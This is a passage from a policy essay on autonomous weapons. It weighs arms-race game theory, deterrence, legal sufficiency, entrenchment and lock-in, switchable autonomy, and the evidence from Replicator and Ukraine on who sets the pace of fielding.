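But a weapon can be cheap and accurate without choosing its own target. The drones in the example could all fly to coordinates that someone entered beforehand. Even against moving targets, one person can select for many weapons. If it takes 20 seconds to look at an image and mark a vehicle, one operator can mark 30 in ten minutes, and a thousand drones would need only 34 operators. Thequality of the decisions suffers, though, because someone who approves a target every 20 seconds may come to accept whatever the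 software highlights. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats this as the central issue, because a human check is worth little unless the person can exercise real judgement. A military with many drones will therefore be tempted to let software select targets well before it has to.

Autonomy may also add less than its supporters expect. A swarm can be more lethal than a single drone and still be no more effective than an artillery barrage, which most armies can already deliver. O'Neill and colleagues note that Russian gunners have hit targets within five minutes of a drone finding them. Much of that time goes on loading the gun, aiming it and waiting for the shell to land, so automating the whole process would mainly protect the crew.

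### The payoff from holding back

Supporters of faster fielding say restraint would achieve nothing because rivals will build the weapons anyway. In 2022 Luckey told an audience in Sydney that the alternative to working on autonomous weapons was leaving the work to "less principled people" (UTS, 2022). He makes a similar argument about exports in a Hoover Institution interview, saying that countries the United States refuses to arm can buy from China or Russia.

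A simple example shows why this reasoning is persuasive. States A and B each decide whether to field autonomous weapons without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fields** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by fielding autonomous weapons. If B fields them, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by fielding. A does better by fielding in both cases, and so does B. Each therefore ends up with 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each state still gains by breaking the promise.

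The result can change if the states face the same choice every year. Suppose each holds back until the other fields autonomous weapons, and then fields them permanently. A state that breaks this arrangement gains one point in the first year and loses one point in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the later losses are worth *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the gain when *d* is at least one half. A state that gives the future this much weight would therefore keep to the arrangement.

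That calculation assumes that the other side notices within a year. If it takes *k* years to notice and respond, restraint lasts only if *d* to the power *k* is at least one half. For a state that values next year at 90% of this one, that allows a delay of at most six years. Optional autonomy makes such delays more likely, since outsiders cannot see a software update. The calculation also assumes that the cheated state survives long enough to respond, which is not the case in Luckey's Taiwan scenario, where the war is over in weeks.

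Penalties can change the payoffs directly. Suppose a state that fields alone loses trade and allies worth 1.5 points, and so gets 2.5 instead of 4. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back (3 against 2.5), while fielding is still the best reply to a rival that fields (2 against 1). Each state's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will field, holding back is worth 3 − 2*p* to A and fielding is worth 2.5 − 0.5*p*. A will field if it thinks *p* is above one third.

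The example gives both states the same payoffs, which real rivals rarely have. An agreement that banned only autonomous weapons would leave Taiwan unable to match China's navy, so Taiwan might be better off if both sides fielded them than if neither did. The dilemma fits two comparable powers better than it fits a small state that needs cheap drones to survive.

### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

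With the penalty, talk can decide the outcome, whereas in the original table each state fields the weapons regardless of what it expects the other to do. If speeches and headlines persuade A that the chance of B fielding is 40% rather than 20%, A switches from restraint to fielding, which gives B good reason to do the same.

Karp and Zamiska write as if the original table applies. They say America's adversaries will develop battlefield software whether or not Americans do, and in another extract from the book, published by Semafor, they describe "a new kind of arms race" in which hesitation "will be punished". Palantir repeats the idea in its 22 points, reproduced in torre.news' *What's in Palantir's 'Technofascist' manifesto?*, saying the only question is who will build AI weapons and for what purpose. The Nation (2025) replied that Karp's programme amounts to a new global arms race. Opinio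 Juris' *Demonstrating the Future of War* (2025) finds the same pattern among startups generally, which use product demonstrations and speeches to present military AI as a strategic necessity and a moral duty.

There is some evidence that each side's beliefs justify the other's. O'Neill and colleagues found Russian manufacturers and military thinkers arguing, almost exactly as the founders do on the opposite side, that autonomous weapons will inevitably spread and that their own country must build them to stay competitive.

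The founders can answer that rivals' weapons are real and that speeches did not create them. The Chinese company Ziyan had reportedly sold its Blowfish A2, an armed drone that can search for and identify targets, to the United Arab Emirates by 2018. China publicly supports limits on such weapons, but O'Neill and colleagues say that this contradicts what its army and ruling party say in private. Luckey accuses adversaries of a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations against Western military AI, according to Slashdot's *Anduril Founder Luckey*. But Russia has openly refused to accept a binding instrument, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign for restraint. The Chinese sales show that China will build these weapons without an agreement, but not what it would do under an agreement that it could check. Talk of a race probably did not start these programmes, though it makes an agreement to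 limit them harder to reach.

The founders also undercut the claim that rivals alone set the pace. Luckey says Anduril used its own money to take its Roadrunner interceptor from a sketch on a napkin to use in combat in less than 24 months. If so, companies affect how quickly weapons arrive, and he and Schwarz disagree mainly about whether that is good. Luckey claims less influence over who receives the weapons. In November he said of America's arms sales, "I'm a dog on a chain and I need to be kept that way," according to *Palmer Luckey at DealBook* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the time he was helping to lead the Pentagon's study of which weapons it will need.

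### Deterrence and the risk of easier wars

Luckey argues that countries go to war only when they disagree about who would win. If a state visibly has enough weapons to defeat an invasion, a would-be invader can foresee the result and does not attack. Karp and Zamiska draw a similar conclusion from the economist Thomas Schelling, who described the power to hurt as a form of bargaining power. They write that a lasting peace often depends on a credible threat of war. On this view, a slow build-up is dangerous because it leaves a period in which an attack looks likely to succeed.

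Luckey's own premise creates a difficulty, because an enemy can count drones in a warehouse but cannot see how well their software would work under jamming, and the owner may not know either. New weapons untested in a large war could make the two sides disagree more about who would win. The deterrent effect comes mostly from numbers and factories, which a state can display whether or not its weapons select their own targets.

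Critics also think that autonomous weapons make it easier to start a war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, assume for the sake of argument that the weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than ordinary ones do. They still expect harm, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces less political backlash for attacking. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, predicts that human passions will make machine wars "easier to start, harder to finish" and no safer for civilians.

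O'Neill and colleagues also see a risk that an opponent will misread the use of machines as a sign that a country is unwilling to lose people, and so doubt that it would keep fighting. They worry most about expensive systems that could hunt an enemy's nuclear forces, such as an unmanned ship that tracks submarines, because a state that fears losing its deterrent has less time to think in a crisis.

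These objections apply less to a country that expects to be invaded. Short-range drones on Taiwan's beaches would increase an attacker's losses but would be of little use for attacking China. The deterrence argument is therefore strongest for defensive weapons held by the weaker side, and it weakens as their range increases.

### The claim that existing law is enough

Luckey once promised that Anduril would always keep a "human in the loop". But in 2025 he told the TED audience that he loved killer robots, and that refusing a technology which could produce better results was an abdication of responsibility. He gave the example of a mine that could tell a school bus from a Russian armoured vehicle. This example supports his argument only if the alternative to a clever mine is a crude one rather than no mine.

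Horowitz gives the legal version of the argument. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction) and to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain (proportionality). These duties bind the people who plan and order an attack, whether they use a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone, so a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon remains responsible for what it does. A weapon that nobody could use lawfully should fail its legal review before it reaches a unit. If this is true, a new rule requiring a person in the loop would add little and might outlaw useful weapons.

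Horowitz (2025) tests the argument on increasingly difficult cases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that has defended American warships since 1980, fires by itself only after an operator switches it to automatic mode. A future missile might use image recognition to find an enemy aircraft after a pilot has launched it, which he regards as a more advanced version of missiles already in service. A robotic aircraft that hunts enemy bombers by itself is a harder case, though a commander would still have authorised the mission. An autonomous tank is harder still, because it would encounter so many kinds of people, vehicles and surroundings. His rule of thumb is that autonomy works best on "cleaner" battlefields, and he finds it easier to imagine reliable attacks on ships or planes than on individual people.

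Luckey's remark that Pandora's box opened decades ago, with radar-hunting missiles and ships' guns, needs the same qualification. Such weapons do meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) confirms. But few civilian devices transmit on the frequencies of a military radar, and an incoming missile looks like nothing else. A good safety record against such targets is therefore poor evidence that software can tell whether a man in a field is a soldier. The Future of Life Institute's *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* accordingly proposes requiring human control only for weapons that target people, which would exempt missile defence.

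Supporters reply that people are also bad at these decisions. Horowitz compares an accurate machine with a sleepless 18-year-old "on their fifth cigarette". Critics such as Schwarz and Renic accept part of this argument. Their paper *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) credits Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar more hopeful about autonomous weapons, with treating soldiers as the flawed people they are. But the comparison is fair only if someone has tested the machine against soldiers in the same conditions, and Horowitz makes his own support depend on reliable testing.

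Existing law also leaves gaps that good machines would not fill. O'Neill and colleagues accept that someone in the armed forces remains legally responsible however unpredictable the weapon is, but they add that operators will not understand some of its decisions in complex surroundings. The law can therefore identify who is to blame for a mistake without having helped that person prevent it. It sets no general minimum for how much a commander must know about the target, and no general limit on how long a weapon may search. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that autonomous attacks have many military advantages, but it asks Congress to write a minimum level of human involvement into law, arguing in part that this would protect military effectiveness.

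Schneider's objection in the 2026 interview was blunter: he asked what good the legal duties were if Pentagon leaders ignored them and nobody investigated. Horowitz answered that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons. His answer is consistent, but the claim that existing law suffices then depends on governments obeying and enforcing that law. The law of war also barely addresses how many such weapons a state may build or to whom it may sell them, so it cannot solve the arms-race problem even if every commander follows it.

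### Three kinds of weapon and what could control them

O'Neill and colleagues call the spread of autonomous weapons "inevitable" because the technology is available and some users benefit from it. But they expect some weapons to spread faster than others, because an armed group or state must also gain more from adopting a weapon than from what it already has. They call this "adoption advantage" and use it to sort autonomous weapons into three categories.

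| Category | Likely users | Chance of spread | Effect | Most promising controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homemade ("minimum viable product") | Armed groups, criminals, weaker armies | Very high | Limited singly, greater in large numbers | Criminal law, clear norms, defences |
| Off-the-shelf military | States and well-funded armed groups | High | Higher, especially at scale | Export controls, purchasing requirements, the law of war |
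| Specialised ("boutique") | A few wealthy states | Low | Potentially the most destabilising | Secrecy, agreements among the few owners |

Homemade autonomous weapons combine hobby drones with free software. O'Neill and colleagues illustrate how little skill this takes with pet owners who built cat flaps that stay locked when the cat is carrying prey. One of the owners learned to code to do it. An insurgent who needed to recognise only the two types of tank in a city could adapt the same kind of software. No government can recall that knowledge, so they recommend laws against misuse and better defences. World Economic Forum (2022) agrees that nobody can contain the code and proposes controlling the drones instead, though that is difficult because farmers and film crews buy the same models.

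Governments have more ways to control off-the-shelf military weapons. Companies sell finished products such as the Harpy, usually under export licences, and an army can specify how much human control it wants when it buys them. Suppliers also respond to pressure. The United States, for example, has persuaded Israel to cancel arms deals with China. However, buyers may copy a weapon without its safety checks or disable the step that requires human approval. In wartime, armies also capture each other's weapons and share them with others who copy them.

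Specialised weapons, such as robotic aircraft that accompany fighter jets, can cost billions of dollars to develop, and their owners have strong reasons to keep the technology to themselves. Limits could also be easier to negotiate because so few states own these weapons, as was once the case with missile defences, but any state that gave one up would want proof that the others had too.

The three categories suggest that a single ban would fail, and O'Neill and colleagues prefer rules on particular uses and effects. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* similarly argues that policy should vary with a weapon's military value, its effect on competition between states and how easily others can obtain it.

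The study gives moderate support to the view that war sets the pace. It argues that armed forces tend to improve what they have and resist radical change in peacetime, but adapt quickly under the pressure of combat. One example is Ukraine's GIS Arta, which selects the gun that should fire at a reported target. Ukrainian civilians developed it, and the army adopted it without involvement from the defence industry or venture capital. The study draws on published sources and three expert interviews, so its findings are informed judgements rather than measurements. One of its authors, Sam Cranny-Evans, was working for Helsing by the time it appeared.

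"Inevitable" is also too strong a word for the study's own reasoning to support. According to the study, further autonomy in off-the-shelf weapons depends more on "will and ethics" than on technical obstacles, and governments can change what they are willing to buy and sell. The word best describes homemade weapons, whose ingredients are already widely available. It is much less accurate for systems that armies order by contract, because an official still has to decide whether the software may choose the target.

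## The case that rules must come before fielding because fielded weapons become entrenched

Officials who order a weapon can still refuse to let its software choose the target. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons expect refusing to become much harder once armies rely on the software. Alexander Kmentt, who runs the disarmament department of the Austrian foreign ministry, warned in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the longer states put off regulation, the harder it will be "to reverse course once these systems proliferate globally". Austria introduced the first UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023, and 164 states backed it.

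Kmentt is describing entrenchment, in which a state would lose far more by giving up a weapon than it would have lost by never adopting it. States can still ban an entrenched weapon, but those with the most to lose may refuse.

### The argument and its supporters

The reasoning has four premises:

1. A state accepts a limit on a weapon only when it can bear the cost.
2. Fielding raises that cost, because factories, crews, suppliers and rivals all adjust to the weapon.
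3. Armed forces are fielding autonomous functions faster than diplomats are agreeing on rules.
4. A binding rule has to win over the states that would give up the most.

If all four claims are true, states may in five years refuse a rule they could accept today. They should therefore agree on it before the weapons are in general use.

Few people dispute the last two premises. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, reports that in June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian bomber bases, with software that could finish the attack if a drone lost its link to its operator. Any one state can still block an outcome at the Geneva talks, and *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which its supporters have asserted more often than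 they have tested.

They also disagree about when it becomes too late. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, once set the earliest deadline, in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016). He argued that a verifiable ban on autonomous weapons is the best solution "as long as no one possesses them", because it stops an arms race at the start and everyone benefits. But he added that arms control would remain "as possible as it is sensible" even if technology overtook the talks.

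Five years later, in *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) proposed a different remedy. He noted that engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, and that a few weapons, such as Israel's Harpy, already complete an attack without human intervention. He therefore gave up on defining and banning a category of weapons and called for a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, with the amount of control depending on the target and the surroundings. He now argued for acting soon because computer vision was making autonomous targeting, which armed forces had long used for a few special tasks, practical for many more.

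The Red Cross wants effective rules in place before autonomous weapons are in widespread use. In 2025 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said the time left to do this was "rapidly shrinking", according to the ICRC. Her joint appeals with the UN secretary-general have become more urgent. An earlier one, quoted in UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, acknowledged reports of testing and use but said it was "not too late to take action". By August 2026 the two were warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported. The Red Cross would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

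Most states favour regulation, while civil society groups want a pre-emptive ban, according to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026). In the BBC's *On the warpath*, Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots gives a further reason to act quickly. Many companies promise that a person will always decide whether to use force, but she points out that they can easily change their minds, as Anduril's founder already has.

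The Future of Life Institute, an American group that works on the risks of advanced technology, argued in its post *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that autonomous weapons offered military powers their easiest chance to cooperate, partly because no strong interest groups were yet pushing for the weapons. The institute worries most about small drones that hunt people. It estimated that each drone could cost $100 to make, and each death $400 after allowing for failures and delivery, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths.

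Whether the deadline has already passed depends on which of these conditions one adopts. Sauer's original condition, that nobody should yet own such weapons, is not met if the Harpy counts as one. The Red Cross's condition is harder to judge. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, describes autonomous weapons as already deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. But Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, nobody had confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly. The nearest case is an alleged Ukrainian test around mid-2024, in which drones in a "Terminator mode" are said to have killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats that report as unconfirmed.

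### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industry and daily life have adapted to it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Kmentt's warning is about this later stage.

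It is hard to know early on what to regulate, which is a problem for Sauer's side. When the Geneva talks began, few delegates could have described the weapon that now matters most in Ukraine, a cheap attack drone with a small module for terminal guidance. Sauer wrote in 2016 that the debate was mainly about future mobile platforms that would seek and attack targets by themselves, and that only precursors existed. A treaty from that year might have banned those platforms, which nobody was about to buy, and left terminal guidance alone. By 2021 Sauer had at least learned from the delay what to regulate, and he thought trying to define a category of weapon was a mistake.

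Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well enough to regulate it early, so he recommended choices that people could easily correct later. For autonomous weapons, that might mean buying drones that can work with or without an operator's approval, and keeping enough operators to require approval again if needed. This approach is less strict than a ban before fielding, and it remains useful after fielding has begun.

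### How an early lead can decide the outcome

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) explains how such a technology can win because it was early rather than because it was better. In one of his examples, the US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and that type then came to dominate American civilian nuclear power.

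In a hypothetical market with two drones, Drone A selects its own targets and is worth 10 to its first buyer, while Drone B keeps an operator in charge through a better radio link and is worth 12. Each purchase makes that model worth 1 more to the next buyer, because production gets cheaper, instructors gain experience and spare parts become easier to find. B's radio isn't ready, so five units at war buy A because they cannot wait.

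| Purchases of A so far | Value of A | Value of B | Penalty on A that would make the next buyer choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | None |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | Any |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | More than 3 |
| 20 | 30 | 12 | More than 18 |

When B becomes available, A is worth 15 and B is still worth 12, so the sixth buyer and everyone after that choose A. After 20 buyers, A is worth 30. If all 20 had chosen B, it would be worth 32, leaving each of them better off by 2. But no buyer will switch alone, because it would give up 30 for 12. All 20 could switch together, but they would gain only if switching cost each of them less than 2.

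The example also connects the pace of development to whether fielded weapons can be reversed. Three early purchases are enough to put drone A ahead of drone B. If investors' money gets A ready a year before B, the investors may have decided which one the army uses for decades, even if A would eventually have arrived without them.

Arthur's result depends on assumptions that fit some buyers better than others. His buyers choose one at a time and ignore the effect on everyone else. A defence ministry buys for a whole army, so it can wait for B or order every unit to switch. Lock-in should therefore be weaker inside one army than among many states. The gains may also level off after a few purchases, and a third drone worth 40 would beat both. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined famous cases such as the QWERTY keyboard and doubted that markets often get stuck with a clearly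 worse product. Drones in Ukraine change so quickly that one model's early lead may not last.

Increasing returns can also favour restraint. Five early purchases of B would make it worth 17, compared with 10 for A, and the army would then have no reason to remove the operator. Supporters of early rules can therefore hope that human control will become entrenched in the way they fear autonomy will.

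### Factories, combat data and crews

Once a factory has been paid for, switching to a rival weapon is harder to justify. Suppose a company spends $500 million on a plant that will make 50,000 drones, each needing $20,000 of labour and materials. Including its share of the plant, each drone costs $30,000. Before construction starts, a rival design with a total cost of $25,000 per drone is the better buy. After the plant is finished, nobody can recover the $500 million, so the army is comparing $20,000 with $25,000 and should stay with the first design.

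A production line that makes autonomous drones can also make drones that wait for an operator's approval. The money already spent is therefore a much stronger reason to keep the airframe than to keep letting the software choose targets. An exception is a weapon designed without a control link, perhaps to make it harder to detect. Adding human approval to that weapon would require a new radio and possibly a new aircraft.

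Combat data improve a drone's software but barely affect its airframe. Image recognition needs many examples, and Sauer notes that these are scarce in war but plentiful for self-driving cars. An army that fields its drones first can record thousands of attacks, use them to correct the software's mistakes and field a better version. A newcomer starts without those recordings. A treaty cannot erase the leader's knowledge of how to improve its software, and Sauer points out that software costs almost nothing to copy and that hackers can steal it.

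The advantage from data is less permanent than a factory, because enemies change their camouflage and vehicles and last year's images lose value. The same recordings would also improve software that only proposes targets to an operator. Data make autonomy perform better, but they give an army little reason to remove the operator unless it already has another reason to do so.

A shortage of soldiers can be that reason. Ukrainian frontline units are at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and some are as low as 30%, according to The Cipher Brief. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, wants to get drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy.

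Only achieving the final aim would make human approval hard to restore. A brigade with 200 drone operators might switch to drones that choose their own targets, keep 20 people as supervisors and send the other 180 to the infantry. If a treaty later required a person to approve every strike, the brigade would have to find and train up to 180 people, and buy control stations and radios for them. A brigade at half strength could not do that during a war. Its commanders would also have planned around attacks that need no radio contact, and younger officers might never have fought any other way. Of the mechanisms inside an army, this one bears most directly on autonomy because it removes the ability to put a person back in charge.

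### One supplier's software

The US Army's new command network shows how quickly a force can come to depend on one company. The network, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects sensors, AI programs and weapons so that commanders can exchange data and decide faster. It runs on Anduril's Lattice software. After nearly a year of rival prototypes from Anduril and Lockheed Martin, the Army chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead the common data layer, which every other program uses to exchange information.

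In September III Armored Corps began receiving the basic layers of NGC2, the first time a unit had replaced an older network model with the new one through a single consolidated fielding process. In October Anduril announced a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The first stage, worth $162.8 million, extends the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific.

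A data layer is harder to replace than most software because other systems connect to it. If 40 sensors, weapons and planning tools exchange data through Lattice, a new supplier may have to rebuild and test 40 connections while soldiers continue to use the network. Each program that joins makes switching more expensive, as in Arthur's example. A unit that has scrapped its older network cannot return to it during the changeover.

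Anduril, by contrast, says that no single company should control every element of the Army's command software, and that a common data layer lets the Army add other firms' products without rebuilding everything underneath. Both accounts can be true, because a shared layer makes the programs built on it easier to replace but is itself harder to replace. How much harder depends on who owns the interfaces. If the Army can publish them and give them to a competitor, most of the connections should still work after a change of supplier.

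The Army isn't locked into the system yet. The $162.8 million is about 9% of the contract's maximum value, and the Army need not spend the rest. The system was also still immature at its large desert test in July. Lawrence reported that the hardware performed poorly in the heat, that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and that the drones there weren't connected to NGC2.

Depending on Lattice is also different from depending on autonomous weapons. NGC2 is a command network, and the Army could use it for decades with a person approving every strike. A widely used network might make a rule easier to apply, because one update could add an approval step for every connected weapon. The danger for supporters of regulation is that another update could remove the step just as easily, and a supplier that sells both the network and the drones would have a commercial reason to suggest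 removing it.

### Jobs, shareholders and rivals

A fielded weapon gives more people something to lose. Workers have jobs on the production line, legislators want to protect factories in their districts, and shareholders have bought in at a price that assumes growth. They all have strong reasons to oppose a ban, while its benefits are spread thinly across people who may never think about it. The Future of Life Institute's remark that no strong interest groups were pushing for autonomous weapons is out of date. Anduril's investors, for example, would now lose money if a rule kept its sales from growing.

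Some rules might not hurt shareholders, however. A company whose drones include a human approval step can still sell many of them, along with their control stations. Shareholders therefore have less reason to fight a duty of human control than a limit on numbers or a ban on the product, unless the company has promised customers that they will need far fewer operators.

A government finds it harder to give up autonomous weapons once its rivals adopt them, even if it has no industry to protect. Sauer warned in 2016 that if one leading state fielded such weapons, others would certainly follow. In March 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to, and that the Pentagon would then have to decide how best to compete.

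In the earlier example of two rival states, once both have fielded the weapons, a state that gives them up alone drops from 2 to 1. Both would still gain by giving them up together, so even rivals have a reason to make an agreement, but each would need proof that the other had complied.

Fielded weapons are also harder to withdraw when many parties have them. Sauer prefers the word "diffusion" to "proliferation" because the technology spreads from many places, including universities and civilian companies, and no state is likely to monopolise it. Two governments can coordinate a withdrawal, but a group that buys hobby drones and copies the software will not take part in the negotiations.

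### Practice that changes what counts as human control

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, describe a kind of entrenchment that does not depend on money or rivals. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), they argued that engineers, officers and crews help set the standards for using weapons through their daily work, alongside treaties and public debate, and often before any diplomat has discussed the matter.

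Air defence shows how a fielded weapon can set the standard for human control. A warship's crew can stop its automatic guns but rarely has time to do more than trust them. Other navies buy similar guns and train their crews in the same way. When diplomats later ask how much human control is enough, governments can point to a weapon that has operated like this for decades and call it acceptable. The next weapon then needs to allow only as much control as that one, even if it attacks vehicles or people rather than missiles.

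Part of this was already visible in the early years of the Geneva talks, when, Sauer writes, some states tried to classify ship and missile defences as "automatic" to keep them out of the debate about autonomy, although engineers see no clear boundary between automatic and autonomous systems. He agrees that these defences deserve an exemption because they mainly destroy incoming munitions. But an exemption based on what a weapon targets would be much narrower than one based on the claim that a person watching a screen is always in control.

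Practice can entrench a low standard without anyone deciding to lower it, so the change is hard to notice and oppose. The practice also began long before the present companies existed, so a rule in 2026 could not precede it. But people other than crews also shape norms. Sauer cites surveys in which opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 56% in 2016 to 61% in 2018, and he thinks it is already almost a norm that people must be able to control their weapons. Bode, Huelss and other colleagues (2023) thought international rules were still possible if some states were ready to lead a process outside the consensus forum.

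### Hardware, use and the autonomous setting

Three things can become entrenched: the hardware (drones, sensors and production lines), the practice of using those drones against certain targets in certain places, and the autonomous setting that permits software to select and attack a target without human approval. According to CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, arms control can apply to a weapon's production, fielding or employment, or to a single feature of it, so states can limit each of the three separately.

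| What may persist | What keeps it in place | What giving it up requires | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Sunk cost, jobs, investors | Scrapping stock and closing or converting factories | Numbers of large weapons, but few small drones |
| Use | Doctrine, habit, success in battle | New orders and retraining | Some evidence after an attack |
| Autonomous setting | Too few operators, jamming, fear of rivals | An update or an order, plus operators and working links | Almost nothing |

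The hardware is the most entrenched of the three, but few of the proposals above would remove it. Kmentt wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the others, so most drones would stay. Sauer would judge weapons by how they are used. He accepts a frigate firing automatically at incoming missiles for short periods at sea, but wants a person with a good view of the situation to trigger every shell from a tank's AI-assisted gun in a city. Those who argue for acting quickly therefore have to show that the use and the setting become entrenched, which large numbers of drones and factories do not establish.

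### Whether switching autonomy off is easy

The most serious objection to this argument is that if autonomy is a setting, a government can change it overnight. Connolly herself says that a software change is enough to let many existing systems attack without a human decision, and a second change could reverse the first. Anzhelika Solovyeva, a security researcher at Charles University in Prague, and her colleague Nik Hynek see optional autonomy, which they call a "switchable mode", as the future of these weapons. On this view, autonomous weapons should be easier to give up than almost any earlier weapon, because no factory would have to close.

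This is correct about the code, but switching the setting off can make the drones less effective. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a day and 500 hit something when the software may choose the target. If an operator had to approve every strike, only 200 would hit, because jamming cuts so many of the links. The army would then need 2,500 drones a day to get 500 hits. The loss would be smaller if operators could mark a target early and leave the last kilometre to terminal guidance, which many proposals would allow. An army that has kept its operators and has good links would lose little by switching the setting off, but one that has lost both would lose more.

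Supporters of early rules also reply that a government can switch autonomy back on as fast as it switched it off. If it promised in peacetime to require human approval, it could break the promise on the first night of a war. A rival would expect this and keep its own software ready. Sauer asked in 2016 how anyone could tell that a particular weapon was not operating autonomously at a particular moment. Other states would have years to respond if a state began rebuilding missiles it had destroyed, but they would have no warning of a changed software setting.

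This reply is sound, but it also weakens the case for hurrying. The switch would be just as fast under a treaty signed before fielding. States that had never used autonomous targeting could still buy drones with cameras and processors, train the software on recorded images and load it when they needed it. Acting early would have the real benefit of keeping crews, doctrine and habits from adapting to autonomy, but it would not make the promise easier to verify.

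AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden, instead argues that the timing of arms control depends more on trust between rivals than on how many weapons they own. It argues that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", a condition that lasted from the late Cold War until post-Soviet optimism collapsed and no longer exists. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. If this explanation is right, states could fail to agree on limits while autonomous weapons are still rare, or manage to agree after they have spread. The 2016 talks give it some support. Only Israel and the United States argued that autonomous weapons might have benefits, and no government was openly promoting them, yet states did not agree on a ban.

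## Who sets the pace: evidence from budgets, programmes and the war in Ukraine

How soon autonomous weapons become entrenched depends on how quickly armed forces receive them. The two explanations of that speed lead to different predictions. If investors and companies set the pace, products should exist before armed forces ask for them, and the kinds of weapon that attract venture capital should reach units sooner. If war and rivalry set the pace, deliveries should rise after fighting starts or a budget passes, and autonomous weapons should also appear in countries with little venture capital.

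Both explanations can be partly right, because developing a weapon and fielding it are separate steps. An investor may fund the development of a drone that an army ignores until a war begins. The weapons may also arrive late because they do not work yet.

### Replicator's missed target

The Pentagon's Replicator programme is a useful test because it had a target quantity and a deadline. Kathleen Hicks wanted "multiple thousands" of drones in service by August 2025 and put the cost at $1 billion over two years. T.S. Allen, who ran the first phase until the summer of 2025, said his team had supplied "hundreds" and had thousands more on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number is secret. Some executives whose firms held Replicator contracts told The Washington Times (2025) that they never learned the target.

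The newspaper spoke to a dozen people, who disagreed about what went wrong. Some said the Pentagon's purchasing system could not deliver on contracts in the time allowed. Others blamed the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, for favouring firms new to defence, some of which had only prototypes. One former official said the Trump administration saw Replicator as a Biden project and gave it "an extremely low priority". Another said the armed services bought fewer drones during the change of administration, and DIU had to compensate with its own purchases.

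Responsible Statecraft reported that some systems were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials selected them, and that the Pentagon struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. DroneXL (2025) and WJBC, both drawing on the Wall Street Journal, described repeated test failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays.

This record fits poorly with the view that investors set the pace. According to The Washington Times' sources, about two-thirds of DIU's work was with small and medium-sized businesses, and roughly 3% was with the prime contractors. Not all the smaller firms had venture backing, but new companies plainly had the access they had asked for, and the programme still fell far short.

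Replicator's origin also fits the demand explanation better than Schwarz's account suggests. Officials set its first military goals with Indo-Pacific Command, whose commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, wants enough drones around Taiwan to create a "hellscape" for an invading force. AV, an established, publicly traded company, won a significant early contract for the Switchblade 600, which Ukraine has used extensively. Anduril's Ghost-X drone was included in the second round of awards, in November 2024.

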